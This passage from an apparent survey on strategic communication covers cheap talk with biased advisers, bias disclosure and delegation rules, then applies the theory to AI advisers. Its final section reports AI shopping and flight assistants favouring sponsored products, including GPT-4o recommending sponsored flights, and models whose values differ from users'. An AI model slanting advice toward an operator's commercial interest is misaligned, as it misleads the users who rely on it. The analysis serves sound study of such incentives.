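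Suppose τ = 0.5, which is roughly the case if |b| is 2.24 and her angle has a standard error of 13 degrees.

1. If she takes his report m at face value, he reports x + t and gets exactly what he wants. Her expected loss on this quantity is τ² = 0.25.
2. She can do better by discounting. A high report may come from a high x or a high t, so her best estimate of x is m/(1 + τ²), or 0.8m.
3. If she chooses 0.8m, he reports 1.25(x + t), and the action is x + t again.
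4. Her best estimate is now 0.64m, so he inflates his report further.

| Round | Her action after a report of m | His report |
|---|---|---|
| Start | m | x + t |
| 1 | 0.80m | 1.25(x + t) |
| 2 | 0.64m | 1.56(x + t) |
| 5 | 0.33m | 3.05(x + t) |
| 10 | 0.11m | 9.31(x + t) |

In general, if she responds to his report m with km, he reports (x + t)/k, and her best response is then km/(1 + τ²). The two responses are equal only when k = 0, the babbling case, in which she ignores his report.

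More complicated codes can't restore exact reporting. If the decision maker were willing to choose every action in some interval, the adviser would get his ideal action whenever it fell in that interval. When he steered her to action a, she would infer that x + t = a and would rather choose 0.8a. Exact reporting fails because she can't tell a high state from a high lean, even though she expects no lean on average.

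### What coarser messages can carry

The adviser can still say whether x + t is above or below zero. The decision maker then chooses 0.71 after "above" and −0.71 after "below". The adviser prefers the action closer to x + t, so he tells the truth. Her residual variance falls from 1 to 0.49.

With more messages she learns more, up to a limit. These figures are new calculations for τ = 0.5.

| Number of messages | Residual variance |
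|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 1 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| Very many | 0.29 |

The two-message equilibrium exists however uncertain the decision maker is about the adviser's lean, but it becomes less useful as that uncertainty grows. Its residual variance is 1 − 0.64/(1 + τ²), which rises from 0.68 at τ = 1 to 0.94 at τ = 3.

A known lean can make advice less informative than an uncertain lean of similar size. If the decision maker knew that t was 0.5, the adviser would say "below" only when x was under −1.28, and the residual variance with two messages would be 0.66.

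### Sellers with private commissions

An adviser with state-independent preferences is more vulnerable to this problem because he has no positive reason to be honest. For example, the seller who earns $2 per unit on product 1 and $1 on product 2 tells the truth only when both messages earn him the same amount.

Now suppose that the adviser's commission on product 1 is between $1.90 and $2.10, and only he knows the exact amount. At exactly $2 he is indifferent. Above $2 he recommends product 1 whatever the facts are, and below $2 he recommends product 2. The buyer learns only whether his commission is above or below $2, and nothing about the products, so she ignores his recommendation. Adjusting her estimates doesn't help, because for any two different pairs of estimates, he is indifferent between them at no more than one commission.

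Diehl and Kuzmics's negative result, mentioned earlier, rests on this argument. *Robust Communication* (Barton, 2025) extends it to general settings with finitely many states and actions. The uncertainty about the adviser's preferences can be arbitrarily small, as long as it is spread over a continuous range and is independent of the state.

The result is less alarming if people do not bother to lie for tiny gains. A seller with a commission of $2.10 gains only about two cents by always recommending product 1. In their online appendix, Chakraborty and Harbaugh use a similar idea for an adviser with a shifted ideal point. If his loss is his distance from that point, his gain from deviating from the state-independent equilibrium shrinks to zero as his bias grows, so even an arbitrarily small aversion to lying keeps him honest once his bias is large enough. If his loss is the squared distance,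 the aversion needed to keep him honest grows with his bias.

A slight concern for the facts can also help. Suppose the think tank from the earlier example, which gets 1 from reform 1 and 2 from reform 2, also gets an extra 0.1 whenever the good reform passes. If the lawmaker now passes reform 2 in 55% of the cases where the think tank recommends it, the payoffs are as follows:

| Good reform | Payoff from saying "reform 1" | Payoff from saying "reform 2" |
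|---|---|---|
| Reform 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Reform 2 | 1.00 | 1.155 |

The think tank now has a positive reason to be honest when reform 2 is good, and a small private preference would not outweigh it. When reform 1 is good, such preferences determine whether it recommends reform 1 or reform 2, and the lawmaker can adjust her response so that the proportions of the two recommendations stay almost the same.

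Barton's general test uses a graph that links each state to every message the adviser sometimes sends in that state. The equilibrium can survive some kinds of slight concern for the facts, even with a little private variation, exactly when the graph has no loops. The think tank's graph has no loops because the think tank sends only one message when reform 2 is good.

The direction of the concern also matters. This equilibrium would fail if the think tank got the extra 0.1 when the bad reform passed. Even sympathy for the decision maker can make persuasion harder. In Barton's example, an insurance broker offers policies with nested levels of cover and wants to sell the expensive ones. If he cares slightly about the customer, cheap talk may no longer persuade her. Steg and colleagues (2025) find that, with two possible states, some equilibria do not survive if the adviser's preferences depend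 slightly on the state, but he can always get his best equilibrium payoff in one that does.

### More issues than motives

The decision maker doesn't need to know the adviser's motives if she can find a question on which all his possible motives agree. Suppose a seller has three products and earns $1 per unit on two of them and $2 on the other. The buyer knows that the better-paid product is 1 or 2, but not which. If the three qualities are independent normals with equal variances, he can truthfully report

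m = θ₁ + θ₂ − 3θ₃.

For every unit this report adds to each of her estimates of products 1 and 2, it lowers her estimate of product 3 by three units. The seller's earnings change by 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 if product 1 pays the seller more, and by 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 if product 2 does.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that an influential equilibrium always exists if the adviser has fewer possible payoff functions than there are issues. Their example is a car magazine that secretly favors one manufacturer. If the magazine knows about enough models or features, readers can believe some of its comparisons without knowing which manufacturer it favors.

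In the three-product example, the number of motives doesn't matter. If the seller earns w on product 1 and 3 − w on product 2, the same report leaves his earnings unchanged for every value of w. The buyer can therefore face a continuous range of motives, as long as one direction is at right angles to all of them. Diehl and Kuzmics's negative result assumes that no such direction exists. This condition is also enough for an adviser with a shifted ideal point when the issues are independent and normally distributed with equal variances and he weights them equally. If she is certain that he is unbiased on issue 3, she can ask him about that issue without knowing his biases on the other two.

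Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that, with only two products, a buyer who is nearly certain of the seller's motive can usually still learn something. Suppose the ordinary seller earns twice as much on product 1, but there is a 10% chance of a seller who earns four times as much on it and always recommends it. The buyer discounts a recommendation of product 1, so her estimates after it are (0.59, 0.32) instead of (0.61, 0.28). The ordinary seller is still indifferent between the two recommendations and remains honest. The buyer's total residual variance is 0.119, compared with 0.109 if she were certain of the seller's motive and 0.167 under babbling.

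### Two advisers with unknown leans

In the 2019 version of their paper on several advisers, Meyer and colleagues assume that each adviser's bias is private. The decision maker knows only a range of possible directions for each bias, and the biases may be arbitrarily large. Both advisers observe the state exactly, and their biases are independent of the state.

Suppose the mayor's two advisers both want to spend more than she does on roads and on parks, but she doesn't know how much more or in what proportion. One reports that roads need 0.5 and parks need 0.6, and the other reports 0.7 and 0.4. As she could with a single issue, she can believe the lower figure for each, so she spends 0.5 on roads and 0.4 on parks. If one adviser is honest, the other can lower her spending by lying but can't raise it, and he doesn't want it lowered, whatever his exact bias.

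Meyer and colleagues call this the min rule. When the biases could point in directions other than "more roads" and "more parks", the decision maker takes the two most different directions that either adviser's bias could have, compares the reports along each, and accepts the lower value. With two issues and no limits on her action, the rule fully reveals the state whenever all the possible directions fit within less than a half-circle.

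Battaglini's construction assigns each adviser a line at right angles to that adviser's bias, so it doesn't work when the decision maker is unsure of the bias's direction, unless only the sign is in doubt. If the bias may be (2, 1) or (−2, −1), for example, the direction (1, −2) is at right angles to both. The min rule requires only a rough idea of each bias and treats the two advisers alike.

Limits on the decision maker's action make the requirements for full revelation stricter. When the mayor's possible budgets form a square, both advisers must lean the same way on each budget line, if they lean at all. The same condition applies when the directions of the biases are known and the biases are large. Her actual advisers disagree about parks, so full revelation would be impossible if she knew the directions of their biases but not their sizes.

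With three or more issues, checking pairs of the most extreme biases is not enough. In one of Meyer and colleagues' examples, each adviser may favor any combination of three issues, and the feasible actions form a tetrahedron with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). If one adviser reports (1, 0, 0) and the other reports (0, 1, 0), the decision maker needs an action that is zero or less on every issue, but the tetrahedron contains no such action. If she knew that one adviser favored only issue 1 and the other only issue 2, she could respond with (0, 0, 1).

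When the biases may be arbitrarily large, a distant action is no safer as a punishment than a nearby one, since what matters is its direction. Meyer and colleagues show that if any fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one in which small differences between the reports lead to only small punishments. (The proof assumes that the range of possible biases has finitely many extreme directions, and it sets aside some exceptional cases.)

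If both advisers could lean in any direction by any amount, full revelation would fail. For any action other than the true state, some possible adviser would prefer that action to the true state. To deter both advisers from lying, the decision maker would therefore have to respond to conflicting reports by choosing both reported states at once, which is impossible.

### Does it help to disclose a bias?

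In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (2003), Morgan and Stocken study investors who don't know whether a stock analyst shares their interests. They find that any such uncertainty prevents the analyst's information from being fully revealed. Under certain conditions, an analyst who does share investors' interests can credibly convey bad news but never good news.

Suppose an analyst advises an investor on a single issue, the value of a stock, which is uniform on [0, 1]. The analyst is equally likely to be unbiased or to want the investor's estimate to be 0.6 too high. In one equilibrium, the investor believes any report below 0.586 and estimates 0.586 after any higher one. She can believe the low reports because only an unbiased analyst makes them; a biased one always reports a high value. But an unbiased analyst who knows that the stock is worth 0.9 can't distinguish himself from a biased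 one.

Forcing the analyst to disclose his bias helps in this case. The investor would learn everything from the unbiased analyst and nothing from the biased one, and her expected loss would fall from 0.057 to 0.042.

But disclosure can also hurt. In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarász (2008) find that in many cases both parties can do better when the adviser can reveal his bias only through cheap talk than when he must disclose it, especially if he might lean either way.

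Suppose that θ is uniform on [0, 1] and the adviser is equally likely to want 0.25 more or 0.25 less than the decision maker. If she knew which, she would learn nothing from him. If she doesn't know and he asks for 0.5, θ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, so 0.5 is her best estimate. In one equilibrium, she grants any request between 0.25 and 0.75 and chooses the nearest end of that range for any request outside it. Her expected loss is then 0.042, compared with 0.083 when she knows his bias, and his is 0.042, compared with 0.146.

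If the state were normally distributed, the decision maker would discount a high request because the higher of the two possible states would be less likely. The two are equally likely under a uniform distribution, except near the ends of the scale, so the cycle of discounting and inflating never starts.

The table, which again uses new calculations, compares the decision maker's expected loss in several cases. Each lean has probability 1/2, and the last column describes one equilibrium in each case.

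| Possible leans | Lean disclosed | Lean hidden |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 or −0.1 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| +0.25 or −0.25 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 or 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 0 or 0.6 | 0.042 | 0.057 |

In the third row, hiding the lean makes the more biased adviser's communication more precise, reducing the loss from 0.083 to 0.071. It makes the less biased adviser's communication less precise, raising the loss from 0.016 to 0.032. Li and Madarász identify the same gain for the more biased adviser.

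Disclosing an expert's bias can backfire for a different reason when experts can prove what they know but sometimes know nothing. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), a decision maker who learns that an expert has an upward bias infers from his silence that he is hiding a low state. She is wrong if he is uninformed. Mandatory disclosure hurts her when the expert's bias is small.

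### Who must know what

The decision maker doesn't need to know the adviser's bias if she knows enough to choose a safe question or, with two advisers, to recognize an action that neither would want. The adviser must know how she will respond to his messages, but he doesn't need to know her prior beliefs exactly. The seller with two products can average over the estimates the buyer might form, and the buyer can still choose a dividing line that makes the seller indifferent.

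But she must know what he expects. If he has a private guess about how much she already likes each product, he may expect one message to earn him slightly more than the other. He will then always send that message, even if his commission is public, so she will learn nothing about the products.

Advisers need to know much less about each other. Under the min rule, an adviser who expects the other to be honest has no reason to lie, whatever the other's bias.

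## Do more dimensions favour asking for advice or handing over the decision?

The decision maker can let the adviser decide instead of asking him what he knows. Under full delegation he takes his own ideal action, θ + b. His choice uses all his information but always differs from her ideal action by b, so with squared losses she loses b² on each issue.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compared full delegation with cheap talk and found that delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. In the standard case, with one issue and θ uniform on [0, 1], a cheap-talk equilibrium with n intervals leaves a residual variance of 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3. With two intervals this is 1/48 + b², and with more it also exceeds b², the expected loss under delegation. Delegation is therefore better than talk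 whenever talk conveys any information. It is also better than babbling, which leaves a variance of 1/12, until b reaches 0.289.

Even full delegation requires some commitment. If the adviser has a bias of 0.1 and chooses 0.6, the decision maker can work out that θ is 0.5 and would then want to overrule him. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme, and that in some cases she does best by handing control to an intermediary.

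### Adding issues

Suppose there are N independent uniform issues, the adviser has the same bias b on each, and there are no limits on the actions. Under full delegation, the decision maker's loss is still b² per issue. With a complete ranking, the expected loss is 1/(6(N + 1)) per issue, so ranking does better than full delegation when b exceeds 1/√(6(N + 1)).

| Number of issues | Loss per issue after a ranking | Bias above which ranking beats full delegation |
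|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 0.083 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.236 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.167 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.089 |

Adding issues makes an adviser's ranking more informative, but if he makes the decisions himself, he still adds his bias b to every issue. Chakraborty and Harbaugh make this point about a manager who always wants the highest possible action on two projects. On a scale from 0 to 1, his superior's expected loss per project is 1/3 if she lets him decide, 1/12 if she ignores him, and 1/18 if he only ranks the projects.

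These thresholds can be too high, because the adviser can sometimes credibly communicate more than a ranking. With two uniform issues and equal biases, the adviser can credibly report the exact difference between the two issues' values. This leaves an average variance of 1/24 per issue and lowers the threshold from 0.236 to 0.204.

### Unequal biases and related issues

The calculation no longer holds when the biases differ, because an honest ranking is then no longer credible. The mayor's total loss is 0.114 if she talks to her head of public works about each budget separately, 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.100 if she lets him set both, and 0.093 if she lets him set parks and sets roads at 1/2 herself.

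Correlation between issues also favors delegation. It doesn't change the loss from delegating, which is b² per issue, but a ranking can't reveal a component that all the issues share. If that component accounts for half of each issue's variance of 1/12, a ranking leaves a loss of at least 1/24 per issue. Full delegation is then better for any bias below 0.204, even with a thousand issues.

### Delegation within limits

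The decision maker can also let the adviser choose from a restricted set of actions and promise to accept his choice. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that this is always at least as good for her as cheap talk. She can offer him the actions that occur in any cheap talk equilibrium, and he will choose among them just as he chose among messages.

She can usually improve on that menu. With one issue and b = 0.1, the actions in the two-interval equilibrium are 0.15 and 0.65, and her loss is 0.031. If she offers 0.2 and 0.7 instead, the adviser picks the lower action in every state up to 0.35 instead of 0.3, and her loss falls to 0.027. This menu works only if she promises to keep to it, because once he had picked 0.2, she would know that the average state was 0.175 and would want to choose that instead.

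A ceiling is much better than a two-item menu. If the adviser may choose anything up to 1 − b, the decision maker's loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0087 at b = 0.1. A ceiling helps the decision maker for any bias below 1/2, whereas full delegation helps only below 0.289. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, gives conditions under which delegating an interval is the best of all mechanisms for a single issue, including those that use lotteries. A constant bias and a uniform state satisfy these conditions.

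### Linking the issues

With several issues, the decision maker can limit the total of the actions instead of each action. Frankel (2016) shows in *Delegating Multiple Decisions* that when the adviser's biases are constant, the best rule may be a ceiling on a weighted average of the actions. According to Kleiner, Frankel proves this for independent normal states with the same distribution.

If the biases are equal, an adviser who hits the ceiling cuts every action by the same amount. The differences between actions are then what the decision maker wants, and only their average can be wrong. She therefore faces a one-issue problem about the average state. For N independent uniform issues, the variance of that average is 1/(12N), so it becomes easier to predict as issues are added. The table compares her loss per issue under several rules, using new calculations for this case.

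| Rule | 2 issues, b = 0.1 | 2 issues, b = 0.25 | 20 issues, b = 0.1 | 20 issues, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| Best ceiling on each issue | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.042 |
| Fixed total | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Best ceiling on the total | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

So extra issues give talk an advantage over full delegation only. A ceiling on the total also benefits from extra issues, and here it beats the ranking in every column. With two issues and a small bias, linking the issues achieves little, and separate ceilings do very slightly better than a ceiling on the total (0.0087 against 0.0091).

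When the biases differ, the weights in the ceiling should be proportional to them. Here the bias towards roads is three times the bias towards parks, so the mayor would count each unit of road spending three times and each unit of park spending once. To get one more unit for roads, the adviser then has to give up three for parks, and the two of them agree about trades at that rate. With the best such ceiling, 2.54, the mayor's total loss is 0.058, compared with 0.063 under separate ceilings and 0.100 under full delegation.

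The mayor could also fix the total exactly, sometimes without needing to promise it. With two uniform issues and equal biases, fixing the total at 1 leads to the same actions as a credible report of the difference, but this does not hold with three issues. Suppose the needs are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the total must be 1.5. The adviser chooses 0.23, 0.23 and 1.03. From the gap of 0.8, the mayor can infer that the lowest need is between 0 and 0.2. Her best estimates are therefore 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and she would like to cut all three amounts. If the adviser expected her to do that, he would stop reporting the gap honestly.

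Kleiner's own example involves a different kind of disagreement. The states on two independent issues are each uniformly distributed between −1/2 and 1/2. The adviser wants the action on each issue to equal the state, while the decision maker wants only a fraction α of it, so he overreacts by her standards. If α is 1/2 and a separate adviser handles each issue, she should let each choose any action within 1/6 of zero. (This figure is recalculated because the interval printed in the 2022 draft is twice as wide.) If one adviser handles both issues, she can do better by allowing him a more extreme action on one in return for a more moderate action on the other.

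Limits can be useful even on an issue where the two parties agree. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, studies an agent who divides finite resources among several categories, subject to a floor or ceiling on each. The best policy may distort a category on which the parties agree in order to curb the effects of their conflict over others. For example, a city might set a floor on library spending because an official who favours roads would otherwise spend the libraries' money on them.

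### Two decisions that depend on one fact

In *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions*, Koessler and Martimort (2012) study two decisions that depend on the same underlying fact. They find that delegation is always strictly valuable if the conflict differs between the two decisions. The decision maker uses the spread between the decisions to extract information, at some loss.

Suppose the decision maker wants both actions to equal θ, which is uniform on [0, 1], while the adviser wants θ + 1.1 on one and θ + 0.5 on the other. Both biases are too large for a separate ceiling on either decision to help her. If she ignores him and chooses 0.5 for both, she loses 0.167 in total.

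She can instead offer him a choice between (0.51, 0.51) and (0.54, 0.44). The second pair gives him more of what he wants on the first decision but has a lower average. He chooses it only when θ is below about 0.39, and her loss falls to 0.159.

The gain is small, but there is always one, because the decision maker can use a small spread between the actions, much as she would use money, to reward the adviser for admitting that θ is low. He wants the actions to be 0.6 apart, so even a small spread benefits him noticeably. It hurts her very little, because her loss grows with the square of the spread.

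Koessler and Martimort show that in the best mechanism, any change in the adviser's information changes both the average decision and the spread, so his choice reveals exactly what he knows. They also conclude that when different principals control different parts of an agent's work, the principals can extract his information more easily if they cooperate.

### What the decision maker must know

The decision maker needs to know the adviser's biases quite precisely to design the best menu for two linked decisions, but other rules require less knowledge. Frankel's earlier paper on aligned delegation looks for rules that do as well as possible against the worst adviser she might face. Under the rules in the first three rows below, every adviser of the kind described behaves as if he shared her preferences.

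| What the adviser may choose | What she must know about his preferences |
|---|---|
| The order of the issues, with a preset action for each place | He wants higher actions in higher states, and treats every issue alike |
| Any actions with a fixed total | He has the same bias on every issue, whatever its size or sign |
| Any actions with a fixed mean and variance | His ideal action rises with the state along the same straight line on every issue |
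| Any actions up to a ceiling on a weighted total | The direction of his bias and roughly how large it is |

She also needs to know how the states are distributed, to set the preset actions, the total or the ceiling.

Frankel illustrates the ranking rule with a strict grading curve and the fixed total with a bonus pool. A teacher who must keep the class average at 3.0 cannot be generous or harsh overall. But a fixed average does not stop a teacher from giving everyone a B, or from giving too many top and bottom grades. Fixing the variance as well addresses both problems.

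Giving the adviser more freedom doesn't help in the worst case, because some possible advisers have extreme preferences. An adviser who cares almost entirely about the total will push it as far as the rule allows, whatever the facts are, so the decision maker might as well fix the total herself. If she may also face advisers who care almost entirely about the spread of the actions, or about other features of their distribution, she should fix the whole list of actions and let the adviser decide only how to assign them to issues. This standard is cautious, and a decision maker who is fairly sure of the adviser's bias gives up a lot by planning for the worst possible adviser.

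These rules lose some of their value when decisions arrive one at a time. With three uniform issues decided together, a ranking gives the decision maker 50% of the possible gain from the adviser's information, and a fixed total gives her 67%. If the adviser must settle each issue before he learns about the next, he can't rank them. Frankel replaces the ranking with a quota, which gives the adviser three actions (0.305, 0.5 and 0.695) to use once each. The quota captures about 31% of the possible gain, and a fixed total captures 39% when issues are settled one by one.

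### Who should decide what

The decision maker can also keep some decisions and hand over others. Habermacher's working paper *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence* (2022) models a firm that must design two products using information about two attributes, each of which matters for both products. In this model, handing over one decision can make managers more honest about the other.

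A simplified case with one fact shows why. Suppose the fact is uniform on [0, 1], both decisions should equal it, and the adviser's biases are 0.2 and 0. If the decision maker keeps both decisions, the adviser's message affects both, so he reports as if his bias were 0.1 on each. She learns only whether the fact is below 0.3 and loses 0.062 in total. If she hands him the decision they disagree on, she loses 0.04 on it, but he no longer has any reason to mislead her about the other.

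With biases of 0.2 and −0.2, by contrast, she does better to keep both decisions. Whatever he gains on one by lying he loses on the other, so he tells the truth and she loses nothing. If she gives one away, she loses 0.04 on it and faces a biased adviser on the one she keeps. Habermacher likewise finds that centralization is best when the conflicts counteract each other. He cites studies that found that more autonomous subsidiaries of multinational companies pass on more knowledge to sister units. That fits his account of delegation, though a correlation can't show whether autonomy causes the sharing.

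The decisions may also interact directly. In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) considers a principal who can commit only to which party controls each activity. If the activities are complements, so that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile, the principal can always get more informative advice by sharing control. If they are substitutes, sharing control always makes the advice less informative, and one party should control both.

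Deimen (2023) finds that when two divisions of an organization hold different information, headquarters often does best to decide for itself if the divisions matter about equally to it. If one matters more, headquarters may do better to delegate to that division, or even to the less important one if the less important one is better informed.

All these comparisons change if the adviser first has to find out the facts. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016), the expert chooses how much to learn about his own interests and how much about the decision maker's. If he will make the decision, he learns only what matters to him. If he has to persuade her, he also learns what matters to her, because otherwise she would have little reason to follow his advice. Her loss from full delegation is then greater than b², because he may never learn what she wanted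 him to use.

In Habermacher's model, managers also choose what to learn. A manager who observes only one attribute has fewer ways to lie profitably, so the firm can gain by denying him information that it doesn't expect him to share. But specialization has a drawback when a subsidiary controls just one product. Its local partners then gather less information in total and focus on the attribute that matters most for that product, ignoring how much the other attributes matter for the other product.

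## What follows for an AI adviser whose values differ on many dimensions?

An AI adviser can share its user's aims on some issues but not others. For example, a shopping assistant may describe products accurately but still favor the ones that earn its operator a commission. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures disagreement separately for each "problem area", so two agents can be aligned in one area and opposed in another.

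Many users can now ask AI models from several competing companies the same question. The closest theory of that situation assumes that advisers can commit to a policy, so it isn't a cheap-talk theory. Its main condition also differs from the one in Battaglini's construction.

### Competition between misaligned models

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user can do well by consulting several AI models when none of them shares her values. They extend Bayesian persuasion to conversations with many rounds. The game has four steps:

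1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will reply at any point in a conversation. This represents the release of a model with fixed weights, the numbers that training sets.
2. The user observes all the rules and decides how to question the models.
3. The models all observe the same facts. The user may know other facts.
4. She talks to each model privately and then acts. Her action and the true state determine everyone's payoff.

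The main assumption, "market alignment", is that some weighted average of the providers' payoff functions, with no negative weights, equals the user's payoff function up to a constant and an error of at most ε. Geometrically, her payoff function must lie in or near the convex hull of theirs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. She doesn't need to know the weights.

Suppose three drug makers each sponsor a model that advises doctors, as in an example from Collina and colleagues. Each model's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes the sponsor's drug. The average of the three payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever of the three drugs the doctor prescribes. Adding a constant doesn't affect her choice, so her payoff function lies exactly in the hull.

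If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average payoff favors drugs over no drug by 0.1, because nobody sponsors doing nothing. The smallest possible ε is then 0.05. Only leanings that differ between models can cancel out, so this shared leaning toward drugs remains.

### Why the user does well

The first theorem applies when a perfectly aligned model could teach the user her best action, given everything that she and the models know. In every equilibrium, her expected payoff is then at most 2ε below what she would get from that aligned model. The proof is short:

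1. Any provider could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned model would use. The user would then learn her best action and take it, so the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched.
2. In equilibrium, no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted average of the providers' payoffs doesn't rise either.
3. That average stays within ε of the user's own payoff, apart from the constant. The switch therefore can't raise her payoff by more than 2ε.

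In other words, if the user were doing much worse than this, at least one provider would gain by telling her everything.

Collina and colleagues use a courtroom example to show that the competition matters. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 if the judge convicts a guilty defendant, 1 if the judge convicts an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. The defense attorney gets 2 if the judge acquits an innocent defendant, 1 if the judge acquits a guilty one and nothing for a conviction. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's.

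Suppose each lawyer chooses a policy as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense attorney says "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when he is guilty, which leaves the judge just willing to acquit when she hears it. The judge hears both lawyers and gets 5/3 on average, the same as she would get by ignoring them and always convicting.

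These policies are not an equilibrium, because the prosecutor could double his expected payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing who was guilty. In every equilibrium, the judge learns enough to get a payoff of 2.

Two further theorems relax the assumptions. In one, the user doesn't act strategically. In every round she honestly states how good she expects each action to be, and at the end she is more likely to choose better actions but not certain to. She still does nearly as well as with full information if her facts and the models' facts are substitutes, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. But the loss disappears only in very long conversations. By a new calculation from the published bound, keeping it below 0.1 in a choice between two actions, with payoffs between 0 and 1, would take about 10²⁸ rounds, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle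 but gives no practical guarantee.

In the other game, the user tests all the models and then uses only the best one, as a company might before signing a contract. She again gets within 2ε of what an aligned model would give her, and this result needs no further assumption about what each party knows. Providers in this game care about what she does and gain nothing merely from winning her business.

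### How this differs from linear independence

Battaglini's construction requires linearly independent biases but not market alignment. A new calculation, assuming squared losses and equal weights on the issues, shows how the two conditions compare. The loss of an adviser with bias bᵢ is the user's loss minus 2bᵢ·(a − θ), plus a constant. When the advisers' losses are averaged with some set of weights, the bias terms vanish for every action a and state θ only if the bias vectors average to zero under the same weights. The user is therefore in the hull of the advisers' losses exactly when such weights exist.

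| Advisers' biases | Linearly independent? | User in the hull? |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (−2, −1) | No | Yes |
| (2, 1) and (1, 0.9) | Yes | No |
| (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −2) | Yes, any two of them | Yes |

In the first row, equal weights cancel the biases, but both advisers agree with the user along the same direction, so Battaglini's construction fails. In the second row, the construction works. If the state is (3, 0), for example, the advisers report the coefficients −3.75 and 7.5 on the directions (1, −2) and (0.9, −1). But both advisers want more on both dimensions, so no average of their biases is close to zero. The smallest average is (1, 0.9), which puts all the weight on the second adviser.

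In this setting, the two conditions can't both hold when there are only two advisers and both are biased, because two biases can cancel only if one is a negative multiple of the other.

The number of issues also matters much more for the hull than for Battaglini's result, which requires two advisers for any number of issues. On n issues, at least n + 1 advisers are needed to surround the user if their biases follow no special pattern. Suppose six advisers have biases in independent random directions, with opposite directions equally likely. By Wendel's theorem, the probability that they surround the user is 81% on two issues, 50% on three, 3% on five and 0% on six or more.

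The approximate version of the condition is easier to meet. If six advisers have biases of length 1 at right angles to one another, their simple average has a bias of length 0.41, so averaging removes more than half of the bias even though the user is outside the hull.

The user can still do well when the hull condition fails. As in the one-issue model, an adviser with squared losses would choose to commit to revealing everything, whatever his bias. Commitment alone solves the problem in all three rows of the table. The hull condition is useful when advisers would gain by committing to hide something, as the two lawyers would.

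### What the experiments measured

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a mixture of models can match a person's values better than any one model. To represent the user's values, they had GPT-4.1 mini, answering as "an everyday person with common sense", rate 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral cases. They then created 100 "AI personas" by rewording the instructions, and had the same model rate the scenarios again under each version. A second test used average human ratings of films from the MovieLens dataset as the user's values.

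The best combination with no negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single persona's on ETHICS scenarios and about 75% lower on MovieLens films, using scenarios and films held back from the fitting. The gains were similar when the personas held six moral outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or were fans of six film genres. In a third test, combinations of nine language models' opinions matched individual Americans' survey answers better than the best single model did.

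These tests don't show that the theorems apply, because the theorems depend on the largest error over the relevant actions and states, and the tests measured an average error. They also used stated ratings, which may differ from what a system pursues when it gives advice.

The second set of experiments simulated the game in which the user picks the single best model. Collina and colleagues used small tables of payoffs with five or six advisers. One table has three states. The user gets 0.92 from the right action in each state, 0.78 from a safe action and 0.10 from anything else. If the states are equally likely, the competition can go like this:

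| Adviser the user picks | What she does in the three states | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1, acting as if alone | Right, safe, safe | 0.83 |
| 2, after improving on this offer | Right, right, safe | 0.87 |
| 3, after improving on it again | Right, right, right | 0.92 |

Adviser 2 gets 0.95 from the right action in the second state and 0.70 from the safe action, so he gains by copying adviser 1's policy and improving it in that state. Adviser 3 has the same reason to improve the policy in the third state.

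In all the tables, the user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, even in the worst equilibrium, and it usually rose as advisers joined. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds in its conference abstract that competition does not always help when the hull condition fails.

### Do AI advisers commit?

Collina and colleagues justify the commitment assumption by noting that today's models have fixed weights and are expensive to train. They expect cheap talk to become more relevant as AI agents keep more memory between sessions. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue that cheap talk is already the right model, because an AI adviser speaks after seeing the facts and can't commit to a policy that an outsider has verified.

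Fixed weights are not enough for the theorems, because the user must also know the model's policy. An operator can change a model's advice with instructions the user never sees, and a company can change a model without changing its name. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study by Wu and colleagues of models that recommend sponsored flights. The original results implied that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time, but the repetition found 45%. Maier and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model between the studies.

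Which model fits best probably depends on the user's situation. If she can test the AI on many cases whose answers she knows, and can be sure it won't change, the persuasion model is a close fit. If she asks it once about something she can't check, the cheap talk model is a closer fit.

### Can a user measure a model's leanings?

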